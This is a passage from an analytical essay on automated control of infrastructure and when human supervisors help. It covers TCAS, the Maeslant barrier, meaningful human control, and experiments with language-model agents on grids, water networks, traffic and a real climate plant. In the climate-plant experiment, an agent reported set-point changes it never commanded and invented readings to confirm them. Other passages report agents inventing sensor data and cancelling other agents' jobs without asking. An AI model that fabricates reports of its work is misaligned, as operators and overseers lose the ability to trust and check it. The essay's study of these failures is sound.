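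The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and part of the conflict warning system. He had no display of the advisories TCAS was issuing to the crews, and TCAS had no input for his instruction.

Either TCAS or the controller alone would probably have prevented the collision. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. Without TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The danger came from combining the two sources of instructions without a clear rule about which had priority. The BFU found the rules and manuals on this incomplete and partly contradictory.

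Bainbridge had warned of this in general terms 19 years earlier. Citing research by Kenneth Enstrom and William Rouse, she wrote that people need to know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or they face the same problems as a human team that has not agreed on who is responsible for what. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicts with air traffic control.

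### When a supervisor helps on balance

The four premises concern accidents in which the controller was wrong. A supervisor can also cause harm by intervening when the controller is right, as happened at Three Mile Island.

Let *p* be the chance that the controller takes the wrong action, *r* the chance that the supervisor corrects a wrong action, and *w* the chance that the supervisor overrules a right one. If both kinds of error do equal harm, adding the supervisor helps only when *p* × *r* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *w*.

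Suppose the controller is wrong in 1 case in 100 and the supervisor corrects half of its errors. The supervisor then helps as long as they wrongly overrule it in fewer than about 1 case in 200. If engineers improve the controller until it is wrong in only 1 case in 10,000, the limit on wrongful overrides falls to about 1 in 20,000. The supervisor may also correct a smaller share of the errors, because they get less practice and have more reason to trust the controller.

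The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. A supervisor who can only stop a train will usually do little damage by stopping it unnecessarily, so a fairly high *w* is tolerable. A supervisor who can switch off emergency cooling needs to be much more reliable. It can therefore make sense to let people add protective actions freely but make it hard for them to cancel one.

### The Maeslant barrier: automation to avoid human error

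The Maeslant barrier protects the Rotterdam area from North Sea storm surges. It protects about 2 million people, according to *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact* (Waasdorp, 2025). Its two floating gates, each 210 metres long, normally rest in docks on either side of a shipping channel. When the barrier closes, the gates float out across the channel, fill with water and sink to the bottom.

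The designers had to keep the chance that the barrier would fail to close below 1 in 1,000 each time it was needed. According to Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, people fail about once in 1,000 times at complex tasks such as deciding when to close the barrier and then closing it. Human error alone would therefore have reached the limit, before counting faults in the pumps, gates and power supply. The contractor chose a fully automatic closure.

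A computer system called BOS decides when to close the barrier. It does so when it predicts a water level of 3.0 metres above the Dutch reference level at Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht. The Rhine keeps flowing towards the sea and fills the space behind the closed gates. If the river carries more than 6,000 cubic metres a second, BOS therefore times the closure for when the tidal current reverses, which leaves more room to store river water.

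#### The reliability figures

Mooyaart (2025), in *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance*, traces how the official figures changed after the barrier opened in 1997.

| Date | Figure | Chance of failing to close when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Design stage | Requirement | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2003 | New estimate | About 1 in 10 |
| 2005 | Estimate that leaves out repairs and recovery by staff | 4 in 100 |
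| After a 2006 study | Relaxed requirement | 1 in 100 |
| By 2008 | Estimate | 1 in 100 |

The 2003 estimate was 100 times worse than the requirement, for two main reasons. The designers had assigned a single failure probability to all the software, whereas the new analysis assigned one to each software task. Even the lowest of these was higher than the designers' figure for all the software. The designers had also assumed a very high standard of safety management, which Rijkswaterstaat, the government agency that runs the barrier, had not put in place.

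These figures show that the original comparison was too favourable to the computer. The computer's designers had removed one source of error and underestimated another. In the 2005 analysis, human error accounted for less than 5% of the chance of failure, while software and hardware both contributed heavily. The figures do not show that a person would have been 100 times more reliable than the computer, because the estimate of 1 in 10 covers the whole barrier and a person would have depended on much of the same machinery.

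Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could not reach 1 in 1,000. It relaxed the requirement to 1 in 100 after a study found that this would mean raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes. To meet the new figure, it improved maintenance and gave staff a role again, with formal procedures for repairing or working around faults during a closure.

People can be useful as a backup without being extremely reliable. Suppose the automatic system fails to close the barrier 4 times in 100, and staff rescue three out of every four failed closures. The barrier then fails 1 time in 100. A team that fails one time in four is too unreliable to make the decision alone, but it is valuable as a backup if it has time to act and its failures have different causes from the computer's.

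#### Later doubts

The reliability of the staff's interventions has not been verified. Waasdorp lists this among the gaps in the official analysis, along with wear in ageing parts and events that the analysis leaves out. He estimates that such gaps could put the true chance of failure anywhere from half the official figure to about ten times that figure. The analysis also uses an outdated method for estimating software reliability. Mooyaart reports that the barrier's managers still struggle to meet the relaxed requirement, and that Rijkswaterstaat's experts think the analysis omits important kinds of failure.

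#### The first automatic storm closure

The barrier first closed automatically for a storm on 21 December 2023, 26 years after it entered service. Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman note in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw* that all earlier closures were tests or were started by its operators.

*Stormvloedrapport SR101* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024) reports that BOS paged the operational team at about 1 a.m. and that the team was in place two hours later. The gates floated out at 8:10 p.m., exactly as predicted, and both were on the bottom by about 9:30 p.m. The water at Rotterdam reached 2.44 metres, compared with the 3.00 metres forecast with the barrier open. The team was there to step in if BOS failed or seemed about to make a wrong decision, but the team did not need to.

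One successful closure is weak evidence about the failure rate. If the true chance of failure were 1 in 10, the barrier would still have had a 90% chance of closing that night. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1 in 100, Rijkswaterstaat would need about 300 closures in a row without a failure, since 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. Test closures add to the record, but tests in calm weather may not reveal faults that appear in a storm.

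The same storm also closed the Eastern Scheldt barrier further south, where people make the decision with advice from a computer. One successful night for each barrier does not show which arrangement is better. The team at the Maeslant barrier had 17 hours between assembling and the closure, so lack of time was no reason to exclude people from the decision. The argument for automation was based on how often people make errors, and a team is kept on site because the computer makes errors too.

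### Meaningful human control

The monitoring centre in Merrimack Valley showed that a person can be present without controlling anything. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 paper by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets out two conditions for control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, but they meant their account to cover other systems too, including self-driving cars.

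The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. If there is good reason not to flood people on a gravel bar, the gate should behave accordingly. The gate that opens in steps meets this condition for the anglers because its designers built that reason into its rule.

A system that does the right thing by luck has not made a good decision. The Cruise car in San Francisco eventually stopped with a woman underneath it, but only because its software had detected a wheel fault.

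The tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must recognise their own moral responsibility for it. A supervisor who cannot follow the system's decisions does not meet this condition, even if they can stop the system.

Unlike a simple demand for a human in the loop, this account implies that an unattended relief valve can be under meaningful human control if an engineer who properly understood the network chose its setting and accepts responsibility for it. Requiring a person to approve a controller's every command does not provide such control if the person approves everything without understanding it. On this view, adding a person at the moment of decision is only one way to gain control, and often a poor one when the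 missing fact was available months earlier to whoever wrote the rule.

The Maeslant barrier may also not meet the tracing condition, for reasons that have little to do with its operators. The fault trees behind its reliability figure run to more than 1,200 pages, and Mooyaart found the current analysis impossible to understand because nobody had kept its documentation up to date. If the barrier failed to close, investigators could identify the people responsible for it, but it is less clear that any of them has understood the system well enough to meet the condition.

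The account does not specify how closely a system must track people's reasons, so an inspector would need more detail to use it as a pass-or-fail test. It also leaves open whose reasons come first when they conflict. A robotaxi company wants its cars to wait when they are unsure, while a fire crew wants the road clear. A car that tracks the company's reasons perfectly may still block the fire engine, so somebody has to decide beforehand which reasons take priority.

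## What language models and other learned controllers change

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Engineers can make it an agent by connecting it to tools such as a simulator or a control system. The agent chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action. A relay works from one or two numbers, but a language model can also process a work order, a weather warning or a message from a fire crew, so it might supply some of the context that older controllers lack.

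### General and situational knowledge

Suppose a gas company feeds a language model the pressure readings from its street mains, and one morning the pressure in one main starts to fall. The model's training text covered many reasons this can happen, such as people turning up their heating, pipes leaking, and crews closing valves. This general knowledge applies to any gas network. But a crew retired this main at eight that morning. That fact is situational knowledge, which is not in the training text, so the model has it only if a person or a connected system supplies it.

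In the earlier notation, training improves the rule *f*, but *f* can identify a retired main only if the readings *y* show it. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 such pressure drops come from rising demand and 1 comes from a retired main. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will estimate a 0.1% chance of a retired main and recommend more gas. That recommendation is right in 999 cases, but in the other it repeats what the regulators did in Merrimack Valley. One line of text saying a crew had isolated the main would be enough to reverse the recommendation.

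General knowledge can still help a model find the missing fact. The model might list a retired main among the possible explanations and check the day's work orders before recommending anything. It might also use the fact that extra gas normally raises the pressure. If a regulator opens and the reading keeps falling, the gauge may have lost its connection to the network. An engineer could write that check as an ordinary rule, but only after thinking of it, while a language model might apply the same reasoning to a fault nobody had listed.

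Other controllers learn from a plant's own operating records. These records describe the site in detail, but only as it was when they were made. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and seven other agencies, warns that changes to a process can make such a model less accurate, which engineers call model drift. Drift usually builds up over months, but retiring a main can make years of records misleading within hours.

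### What AI does in control rooms

Documents from governments and grid operators describe AI that mostly forecasts and advises. According to CISA, predictive models typically run close to the equipment, where they are used to check for early signs of faults and estimate when machines will need maintenance. Language models are typically used in business departments, sometimes on data exported from the control network. Some modern programmable logic controllers already use small trained models to act directly, for tasks such as balancing loads or holding a known safe state.

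*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes using machine learning to forecast how much energy the grid's batteries hold and how much power large, flexible users will draw, from five minutes to a week ahead. ERCOT was also developing a tool to detect abnormal market prices, most of which came from wrong input data. Under the existing rule-based checks, some of these errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT lists language models only as a possible future aid that might, for example, recommend load shedding to operators in an emergency.

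*Control Room of the Future*, a set of slides by Choi from a US national laboratory, presents a language model that helps operators interpret alarms. It too assists the operator, who still makes the decision.

Traffic signals and water networks seem to be at a similar stage. Police officers usually still take over the signals when a crash blocks a junction, according to *Virtual Traffic Police* (Wei, Wang and Yang, 2026). *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research projects in which language models wrote control rules for water networks or suggested pump schedules to human operators. Robotaxis are the main exception, because their learned software steers on public streets without a person approving each move. The CISA and ERCOT documents date from 2025, so some operators may have gone further since.

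### Work orders, weather and warnings as inputs

Language models could help because many of the facts controllers lacked in past accidents already existed in writing. The gas plants that lost power in Texas in 2021 had addresses and electricity accounts, and the haulier at Hixon had measured its load. Unlike a relay, a language model can read documents, and giving it one costs much less than installing a sensor.

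The easiest use may be to check plans before work starts, when nobody is in a hurry. Suppose a utility issues 10,000 work orders a year, and 5 of them would cut a controller off from the thing it measures. A model that catches 90% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would catch 4 or 5 dangerous orders and raise about 200 false alarms. If each false alarm takes an engineer half an hour to check, that adds up to 100 hours a year, which costs much less than a single serious accident. The orders it misses leave the utility no worse off than before, as long as engineers keep checking for themselves.

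Two experiments tested whether written context can also improve control as it happens.

#### A simulated water network

Wen and colleagues simulated a 97-node water network in EPANET, a standard water simulator. A language model predicted water demand, on a scale from 0 to 4, from descriptions of events such as a busy evening at a dining hall. A separate learned controller used these predictions to set pump speeds and valves. The language model did not operate the pumps directly because such models can be slow and may output settings that break physical limits.

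The table shows how often pressure went outside the allowed range of 20 to 100 pounds per square inch (psi).

| Controller | Above 100 psi | Below 20 psi |
|---|---|---|
| EPANET's simple built-in rule | 93.49% | 3.09% |
| Learned controller without predictions | 19.56% | 17.73% |
| Learned controller with two-hour predictions | 12.99% | 20.46% |
| Learned controller with six-hour predictions | 7.57% | 14.95% |

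The six-hour predictions cut violations of the upper pressure limit by more than half. But even the best learned controller let pressure fall too low about five times as often as the simple rule, which avoided low pressure by keeping pressure too high nearly all the time.

Using a larger language model made almost no difference. Upper-limit violations stayed between 7.56% and 7.59% across three models of very different sizes. The coarse five-step scale may have hidden differences between the models, but the result is consistent with the information mattering more than the model's general ability.

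The experiment also made the context unusually reliable. A language model wrote the event descriptions from the actual demand figures, so they were always consistent with what happened next. A real events calendar can list concerts that are later cancelled, and it omits unplanned events such as burst pipes. The researchers also trained the six-hour version at 25 times the learning rate of the controller without predictions, so some of the improvement may come from the training rather than the context.

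#### A simulated junction

Wei and colleagues simulated one busy junction for an hour in the traffic simulator SUMO. One controller they tested favours the lanes with the most traffic pressure, which depends on queue length. This works badly after a crash, because the blocked lanes have long queues that a green light can't clear. The researchers gave a language model a short description of the incident and let it adjust the weight the controller gave each lane.

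In heavy traffic, a crash that blocked one approach caused an average delay of 306 seconds per vehicle with the ordinary controller. The language model cut this to 263 seconds, and to 232 when it could also look up records of similar incidents. The improvement was smaller for roadworks, where the delay fell from 140 seconds to 135.

Without the past records, the model sometimes did not fully apply a correct fact it was given. In one example, the description made clear that roadworks had closed a lane, but the model gave that lane half its normal weight instead of none. In moderate traffic with a different controller, the model's adjustments raised the average delay at the roadworks from 55 seconds to as much as 60 without the records, and lowered it to 49 with them.

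The researchers tested four kinds of incident, two of which had no past records. When an ambulance needed priority, the model first chose poor settings, then good ones after another language model criticised its first attempt. A real ambulance might not benefit from the second attempt. The researchers also assumed that an accurate description of each incident was available, which on a real street would have to come from cameras or drivers' reports.

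#### Wrong and outdated documents

Documents help only if they are correct and the model can retrieve them. ERCOT describes much of its own data as "incomplete, inconsistent, dispersed, and difficult to access". *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that searches manuals, incident tickets and notes on how the grid is connected to help grid operators. An attacker alters one of these sources, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. The scenario concerns security, but a note that nobody had updated since the last rebuild could mislead the assistant in the same way.

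### Agents that repair a simulated grid

Other researchers have let language models choose control actions directly. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) tested an agent called GridDebugAgent on 39 simulated grid failures. The agent proposed an action, the PandaPower simulator calculated the effect, and the agent tried again if any voltage or line was still outside its limits. It fully repaired 17 of the 39 failures (44%) and reduced the total number of violated limits from 497 to 237.

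The agent's success rate fell as the networks grew. It repaired 8 of 13 failures on a network with 14 buses (the points where lines, generators and users connect), 6 of 13 on one with 30, and 3 of 13 on one with 57. Larger networks needed more steps than the agent was allowed, so a higher limit might have helped. For comparison, the Texas grid has about 1,250 generating units, in addition to its lines and users.

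The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models would probably do better. In an earlier experiment, *Grid-Agent* (2025), several newer models resolved every simulated violation. The two experiments used different failures and tools, so the gap between 44% and 100% cannot be attributed to the models alone.

In both experiments, the simulator had complete and accurate information about the grid, so an agent could not fail because somebody had disconnected a line without recording it. These tests therefore measure how well an agent uses the information it has, and even a perfect score would not show what it would do with a fact missing. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on power grids, vehicles, computing and communications, and finds gaps in all four fields between what benchmarks measure and what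 real operation requires.

Simulators are an important safeguard because they can expose mistakes that are hard to see in a written plan. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) gives the example of a plan for restoring power that reads well but cuts off the wrong line. A person skimming the explanation or a second language model would miss the error, but calculating the plan's effect on the network reveals it. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) also have a hidden program recalculate the physics before it scores an agent's report. They found that agents differed in their engineering habits as well as their answers, such as whether they wasted checks by repeating them and whether they backed their reports with evidence.

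### An agent on real equipment

*Narrow and Deep* (2026) reports 14 live runs in which a language-model agent adjusted a real climate-control plant. Every command had to pass through a safety layer, a separate program that enforced fixed limits. In one run the agent adjusted a humidity set point as a careful operator might, raising it from 5% to 6% and then lowering it to 5.5% when the air neared the top of the target range.

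Across all the runs, the safety layer blocked 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen of the blocked commands would have changed a set point that was off limits for that run, and 11 of those 15 concerned the chilled water temperature. The agent's reference material on the plant included advice to adjust the chilled water together with the supply air, which was sensible in general but did not apply under that day's rules.

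In another run, the agent reported changing a set point five times over 3 hours and 10 minutes, and four of those reports included readings that seemed to confirm the change. It had not issued any of the commands. Twice it received a real reading showing that the set point had not moved, and it attributed the difference to the plant. The agent's process model no longer matched the process, as in the sensor failures at Taum Sauk, but here the sensors were right and the agent had made up the readings that contradicted them.

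The safety layer could not have caught this, because it checks commands and the agent sent none. A program that compares the agent's reports with the log of commands it sent could have caught it.

### Missing facts and overlooked facts

A broken sensor wire often leaves a controller with no signal, and engineers can design the controller to stop when that happens. A language model with missing data may instead make up something plausible. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) examined agents that answer questions about industrial equipment and found that their failures included invented equipment numbers and sensor readings. It attributes many of these failures to poor access to data rather than poor reasoning, so better-organised records might prevent them.

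Agents also fail to look up or use information that is available to them. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failures on simulated household tasks and 30 on tasks with everyday apps. In 8 of the household failures and 11 of the app failures, the agent acted without first getting information it needed. Some agents found the right document but assumed what it contained instead of opening it. In other failures, the agent already had the information but did not use it. Adding another data feed would not help with either problem, because the information was already available.

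Agents respond to incomplete instructions differently depending on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) removed parts of the instructions for various computer tasks. When the goal or background information was missing, agents usually left the task unfinished, and they kept to the rules more than 90% of the time. When a constraint was missing, they complied with it only 4.7% of the time, having never been told about it. This matters for infrastructure because a missing goal gets noticed when the task proves hard to finish, while a task with a missing constraint, such as "people fish below this dam", still looks complete.

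### Right on average and right every time

A controller may face nearly the same decision thousands of times, so a good average is not enough. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 recent models answer questions most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The estimated chance of being right on all 16 tries at a family, four per question, averaged 85.8% for the five best models.

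The models' errors cluster on particular questions. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 tries right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16), but the real figure is higher. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which did best, was right on 97.8% of single tries and got at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of questions, so asking it again almost never turned a wrong answer into a right one.

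Asking a different company's model may not help either. In one family of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while nearly all of them handled the other three. Models used to check each other can therefore fail together, like two regulators that sense the same pipe.

Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. For one of Google's models, extra reasoning raised the rate of consistent success from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Models may therefore be unreliable at supplying missing context from camera images, such as a view of a gravel bar below a dam.

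In another 8% of wrong answers, the models solved the familiar version of a problem or accepted a false assumption in the question. A typical case is a well-known riddle with one crucial detail changed. The models had the relevant fact about the situation but still answered according to the general pattern. A model that reads "main retired at 8 a.m." and still treats the falling pressure as ordinary demand would make the same kind of mistake.

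These percentages do not apply to control rooms. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, which makes models look worse than they would on a random sample. On the 136 original questions, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three out of four people solved. The study shows that a high average can hide failures that repeat, but it does not show that people are more reliable than the best models.

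### Several agents sharing a resource

If many companies use AI agents to control their equipment, each agent's situation will include what the others are doing. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single agent, the coordinator, that served all the users. Its 77 scenarios were built around four shared resources, including a computing budget and a clinic's calendar. None involved physical infrastructure, but the computing budget resembles a power shortage because demand exceeded supply and some jobs mattered more than others.

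On the computing budget, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result with Anthropic's Opus 5 model and 32% with its smaller Sonnet 5. Teams of separate agents achieved 30% and 12%, respectively, when they could message each other, and 7% and 2% when they couldn't. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, a smaller share of the agents ever acted. With Sonnet 5, that share fell from 66% to 10%. With some other companies' models, agents often cancelled or cut back each other's jobs without asking.

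Sharing information did not always solve the problem. In the clinic, urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar, and in half the scenarios the facts about each patient arrived over several calls. Teams using Opus 5 succeeded with 70% of patients in those scenarios, compared with 85% for the coordinator. Yet for 80% of the patients the teams missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. In 57% of cases, the agent handling the patient had them when it took its last action and still did not book the appointment in time.

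Clearer instructions fixed much of this. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to offer urgent patients any alternative to a same-day visit, to act on relevant information whoever it came from, and to book before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Adding a lead agent to set priorities also improved results on the computing budget. A grid operator could similarly set priorities in advance for data centres' agents, but it would need the authority to make the owners follow those priorities.

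Identical agents can also make identical choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread their requests so that the group could complete up to eight jobs. Groups using one model, Sol, completed an average of 6.0 jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when the researchers gave each agent a different number, but fell to 5.1 when all nine received the same number. The different numbers gave the agents a way to avoid all choosing the same option. A second model, Gemini, also did best with different numbers, while a third, Haiku, always chose the same option whatever its number. Virginia's data centres had a similar problem with much simpler controls, when a shared counting rule took many of them off the grid at once.

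### Official guidance

In December 2025, CISA, the NSA and their partners published non-binding principles for using AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that run physical processes. The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because it may be unreliable and can invent information. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and to make sure any process using AI can return to ordinary automation or manual control.

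CISA also recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI instead of giving the AI lasting access to the network. This limits the damage that a faulty or hacked model can do, but it also means the model has only the data it is sent. If a utility exports pressure readings but not work orders, its advice will come from a model that has no information about the retired main.

The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses, so that they notice when it is wrong. They also advise operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. For many protective tasks it would, since a device such as a relief valve works without the information in a work order.

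Models have improved a great deal since these principles appeared, which weakens the objection that models are unreliable. The problem of situational knowledge is unchanged, because even a better model can't account for the retired pipe unless its input includes that information.

### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act, unlike these principles, is binding law. Its high-risk rules cover safety components of infrastructure, and one example in the preamble is a system that monitors water pressure. The preamble describes safety components as protecting people or equipment but not being needed for the infrastructure to function, which suggests that an AI system that only runs the pumps might not count.

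The Act's own definition is wider and includes a component whose failure or malfunction would endanger people or property, which could cover a pump controller. But a controller that lacks context can cause harm without failing or malfunctioning in the usual sense, so it is uncertain how the definition applies to accidents in which everything works as built. Once a system counts as high-risk, its provider must also analyse the foreseeable risks of normal use, which should include harm caused by missing context.

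Two of the Act's duties roughly match the two kinds of knowledge. Providers must use training and test data that take account of the specific setting where the system will be used. The organisation that uses the system must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A regulator could reasonably argue that pressure readings without a record of which pipes are in service fail the second requirement, but the Act does not list the facts a controller needs.

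None of these duties applies yet. They have been postponed to December 2027 for infrastructure and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

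## Which decisions are most exposed

The same device can be much more likely to lack a decisive fact in one decision than in another. A relay that disconnects a short-circuited power line is nearly always right to do so. Reconnecting the line a few seconds later is much more likely to be a mistake, because the fault may still be there or somebody may be touching the fallen wire. A controller's sector and role, which largely determine whether it counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, are therefore a poor guide to how likely it is to lack such a fact.

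The expected loss per action is the chance that the controller lacks a decisive fact when it acts, multiplied by the loss that follows if it does. A decision is therefore more exposed when either is higher.

### Features that raise exposure

Indirect measurement raises *p* because the link between a proxy and the real condition can break while the reading still looks normal. The pressure regulators in Merrimack Valley responded to the pressure in a main that a crew had disconnected from the lines serving customers. For each proxy, it helps to ask how the link could break and whether anything would reveal the break.

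*p* is also higher when an action has effects beyond the area that the sensors cover, as at Cleveland Dam, where no instrument could detect the people in the river. Engineers can check for this by marking on a map the area the sensors cover and everywhere the action changes the water, gas, voltage or traffic. They then look for affected places that the sensors don't cover.

Work in progress, or recovery after a fault, puts a plant in a state its designers may not have planned for. At Moerdijk, an automatic device trapped gas in a reactor during a restart. Grid records suggest this problem is common. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) lists the five most frequent organisational and human root causes of the grid events NERC processed from 2020 to 2024. The second is that job planners did not identify special circumstances, and the fifth is that nobody considered how systems would interact.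 Reviewers assigned these causes after the event, when the overlooked circumstance was easy to see.

Some decisions depend on what a person intends or has the authority to order. For example, when a Waymo car lost sight of a police officer, it needed to treat the officer's order as still in force, which it could not have determined from any measurement of the road.

Two other features mainly raise *L*. When many devices follow the same rule, one missing fact can make them all act wrongly at once, as happened when Virginia's data centres disconnected from the grid together in 2024. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) records that since 2022 NERC has analysed numerous disconnections of computing sites in the eastern and Texas grids that planning studies had not predicted. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that in 2025 data centres twice cut their demand by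 more than 1,000 megawatts, and many more times by over 100 megawatts.

The last feature is irreversibility. If an action does harm at a steady rate, the total harm is that rate multiplied by the time it takes someone to notice and undo the action. A network company can reconnect a district within the hour, but when a pump in Sandy put acid into the city's pipes, nobody could undo the release.

### Speed

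Having to act quickly raises the risk and also rules out one of the remedies, which is asking a person. A controller that has to act within milliseconds cannot wait to see whether the condition passes or compare a second source. A slow decision can have several of the features above and still be fairly safe, because somebody has time to find the missing fact.

A controller's speed is a poor guide to how quickly it needs to act. A relay has to be quick because a short circuit can wreck equipment and destabilise a grid in well under a minute. The Cruise car in San Francisco started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, although waiting a minute would only have blocked a lane.

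The important limit is how long a decision can wait without causing much harm, and designers can often extend it. In the first section's hypothetical lake example, a controller that prompted people when the water was 10 centimetres lower would give them another 33 minutes to answer.

### Eight decisions compared

The entries in this table are judgements based on how the equipment works and on past accidents. Nobody has measured them.

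| Decision | Features that usually apply | Longest wait that does little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing a line fault | Same rule in many devices | A fraction of a second |
| Reconnecting the line afterwards | Recovery after a fault, effects beyond the sensed area, same rule in many devices | Seconds to minutes |
| Choosing which users to cut off | Effects beyond the sensed area, same rule in many devices | Under a second after a sudden loss of supply, longer in a lasting shortage |
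| Opening a spillway | Indirect measurement, effects beyond the sensed area, irreversible action | Minutes to hours |
| Dosing a chemical | Indirect measurement, irreversible action | Minutes while water is flowing, hours at an idle well |
| Opening a gas regulator when pressure falls | Indirect measurement, effects beyond the sensed area, work in progress, irreversible action | Minutes |
| Closing train doors | Indirect measurement, dependence on intention | Several seconds |
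| Pulling a car over after a crash | Indirect measurement, effects beyond the sensed area, recovery after a fault, same rule in many devices, irreversible action | A minute or more once the car has stopped |

Clearing a line fault is the fastest of these decisions and probably the least exposed. A very large current is strong evidence of a short circuit, disconnecting the line is right whatever caused the short, and operators can restore the line later, so engineers have been able to leave the job to simple relays.

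Train doors show how dividing a decision can help. A "doors closed" circuit is a proxy for nobody being caught in the doors, and it may not detect a thin strap. A parent may also still be on the platform when their child is on the train. But closing the doors is easy to undo until the train moves, so the check matters most just before departure. Chemical dosing decisions can be divided similarly. Adjusting the dose by a few per cent at a running plant needs little supervision, but starting a pump at a well that has been idle for two years warrants a phone call first.

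The danger of a decision doesn't depend only on how many of these features it has. A car's misjudgment of an officer's order may have only one and still cause harm. The decision to pull over after a crash has five, but a company can remove most of the danger by making the car stay where it is.

### When to consult a person

Suppose a controller can pause and ask someone before it acts. Let *h* be the chance that this person catches the missing fact and prevents the loss, and let *C* be the cost of the delay, including the person's time. Asking is worthwhile if *p* × *h* × *L* exceeds *C*.

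Here is the rule with invented figures for two decisions:

| | Clearing a line fault | Opening a spillway |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance of a decisive missing fact | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| *h*, chance that the person catches it | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| *L*, loss avoided | $10 million | $10 million |
| *C*, cost of delay | $5 million | $1,000 |
| *p* × *h* × *L* | $1,000 | $450,000 |
| Ask? | No | Yes |

A person is unlikely to help with the line fault, because people in the control room have hardly more information than the relay. The short circuit also continues during the delay, which is why waiting is so harmful. At the spillway, somebody can look at the river or a camera, and a few minutes' delay does almost no harm.

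Neither answer depends much on the guesses. Asking about the spillway would be worthwhile as long as *p* was above 1,000 ÷ (0.9 × 10 million), or about 1 in 9,000. Asking about the line fault would not be worthwhile even if a decisive fact were missing every time, because the expected benefit would be only 0.1 × $10 million, or $1 million.

The rule leaves out the possibility that the person stops a correct action. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, by Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman, sets out a fuller criterion for choosing between a person and a machine to detect failures. It uses the chances that each will miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the harm from wrong decisions, the benefit of right ones, and how likely a failure is.

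To add wrongful overrides to the simpler rule, let *w* be the chance of one, as before, and *M* the resulting loss. Asking is then worthwhile only if *p* × *h* × *L* is greater than *C* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *M*. Take an emergency cooling system with *p* = 0.01, *h* = 0.5, *w* = 0.02, and *L* and *M* both equal to $10 million. Asking saves an expected $50,000 but costs an expected $198,000 in wrongful overrides, so asking would be a bad idea even if the answer came instantly.

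#### Estimating the chance of a missing fact

The rule helps least where its answer depends closely on *p*. Suppose that starting the pump at a rarely used well risks a loss of $1 million, that a person would catch half of the problems, and that asking costs $500. Asking pays if *p* is above 1 in 1,000. The utility would need about 3,000 starts in a row with no decisive fact missing to show with 95% confidence that *p* is lower than that. At one start a week, this would take 58 years, and the utility would surely replace the pump or rebuild the pipes in that time.

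Expert judgement can fill some of the gap, but experts can estimate the chance only of surprises they think of. An estimate built from a list of known hazards will tend to be too low because part of *p* comes from surprises nobody has thought of.

It helps that *p* changes from day to day in ways people can predict. Suppose a gas company has crews working on its network 10 days a year, and 90% of the dangerous situations arise on those days. Posting somebody at the regulators only on those days would cover 90% of the dangerous situations with less than 3% of the staff time needed to do it all year. The company can tell that this is worthwhile without knowing the exact value of *p*.

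#### Many requests at once

The harm from delay also varies, because *C* includes any time spent waiting behind other requests, as with the queue of stalled robotaxis. *C* is best estimated for the busiest hour in which the controller is likely to send a request.

Frequent requests can also reduce *h*. The spillway's break-even figure of 1 in 9,000 assumes that the person would still catch 90% of problems after approving thousands of harmless openings, which is hard to believe given the experiments on automation bias.

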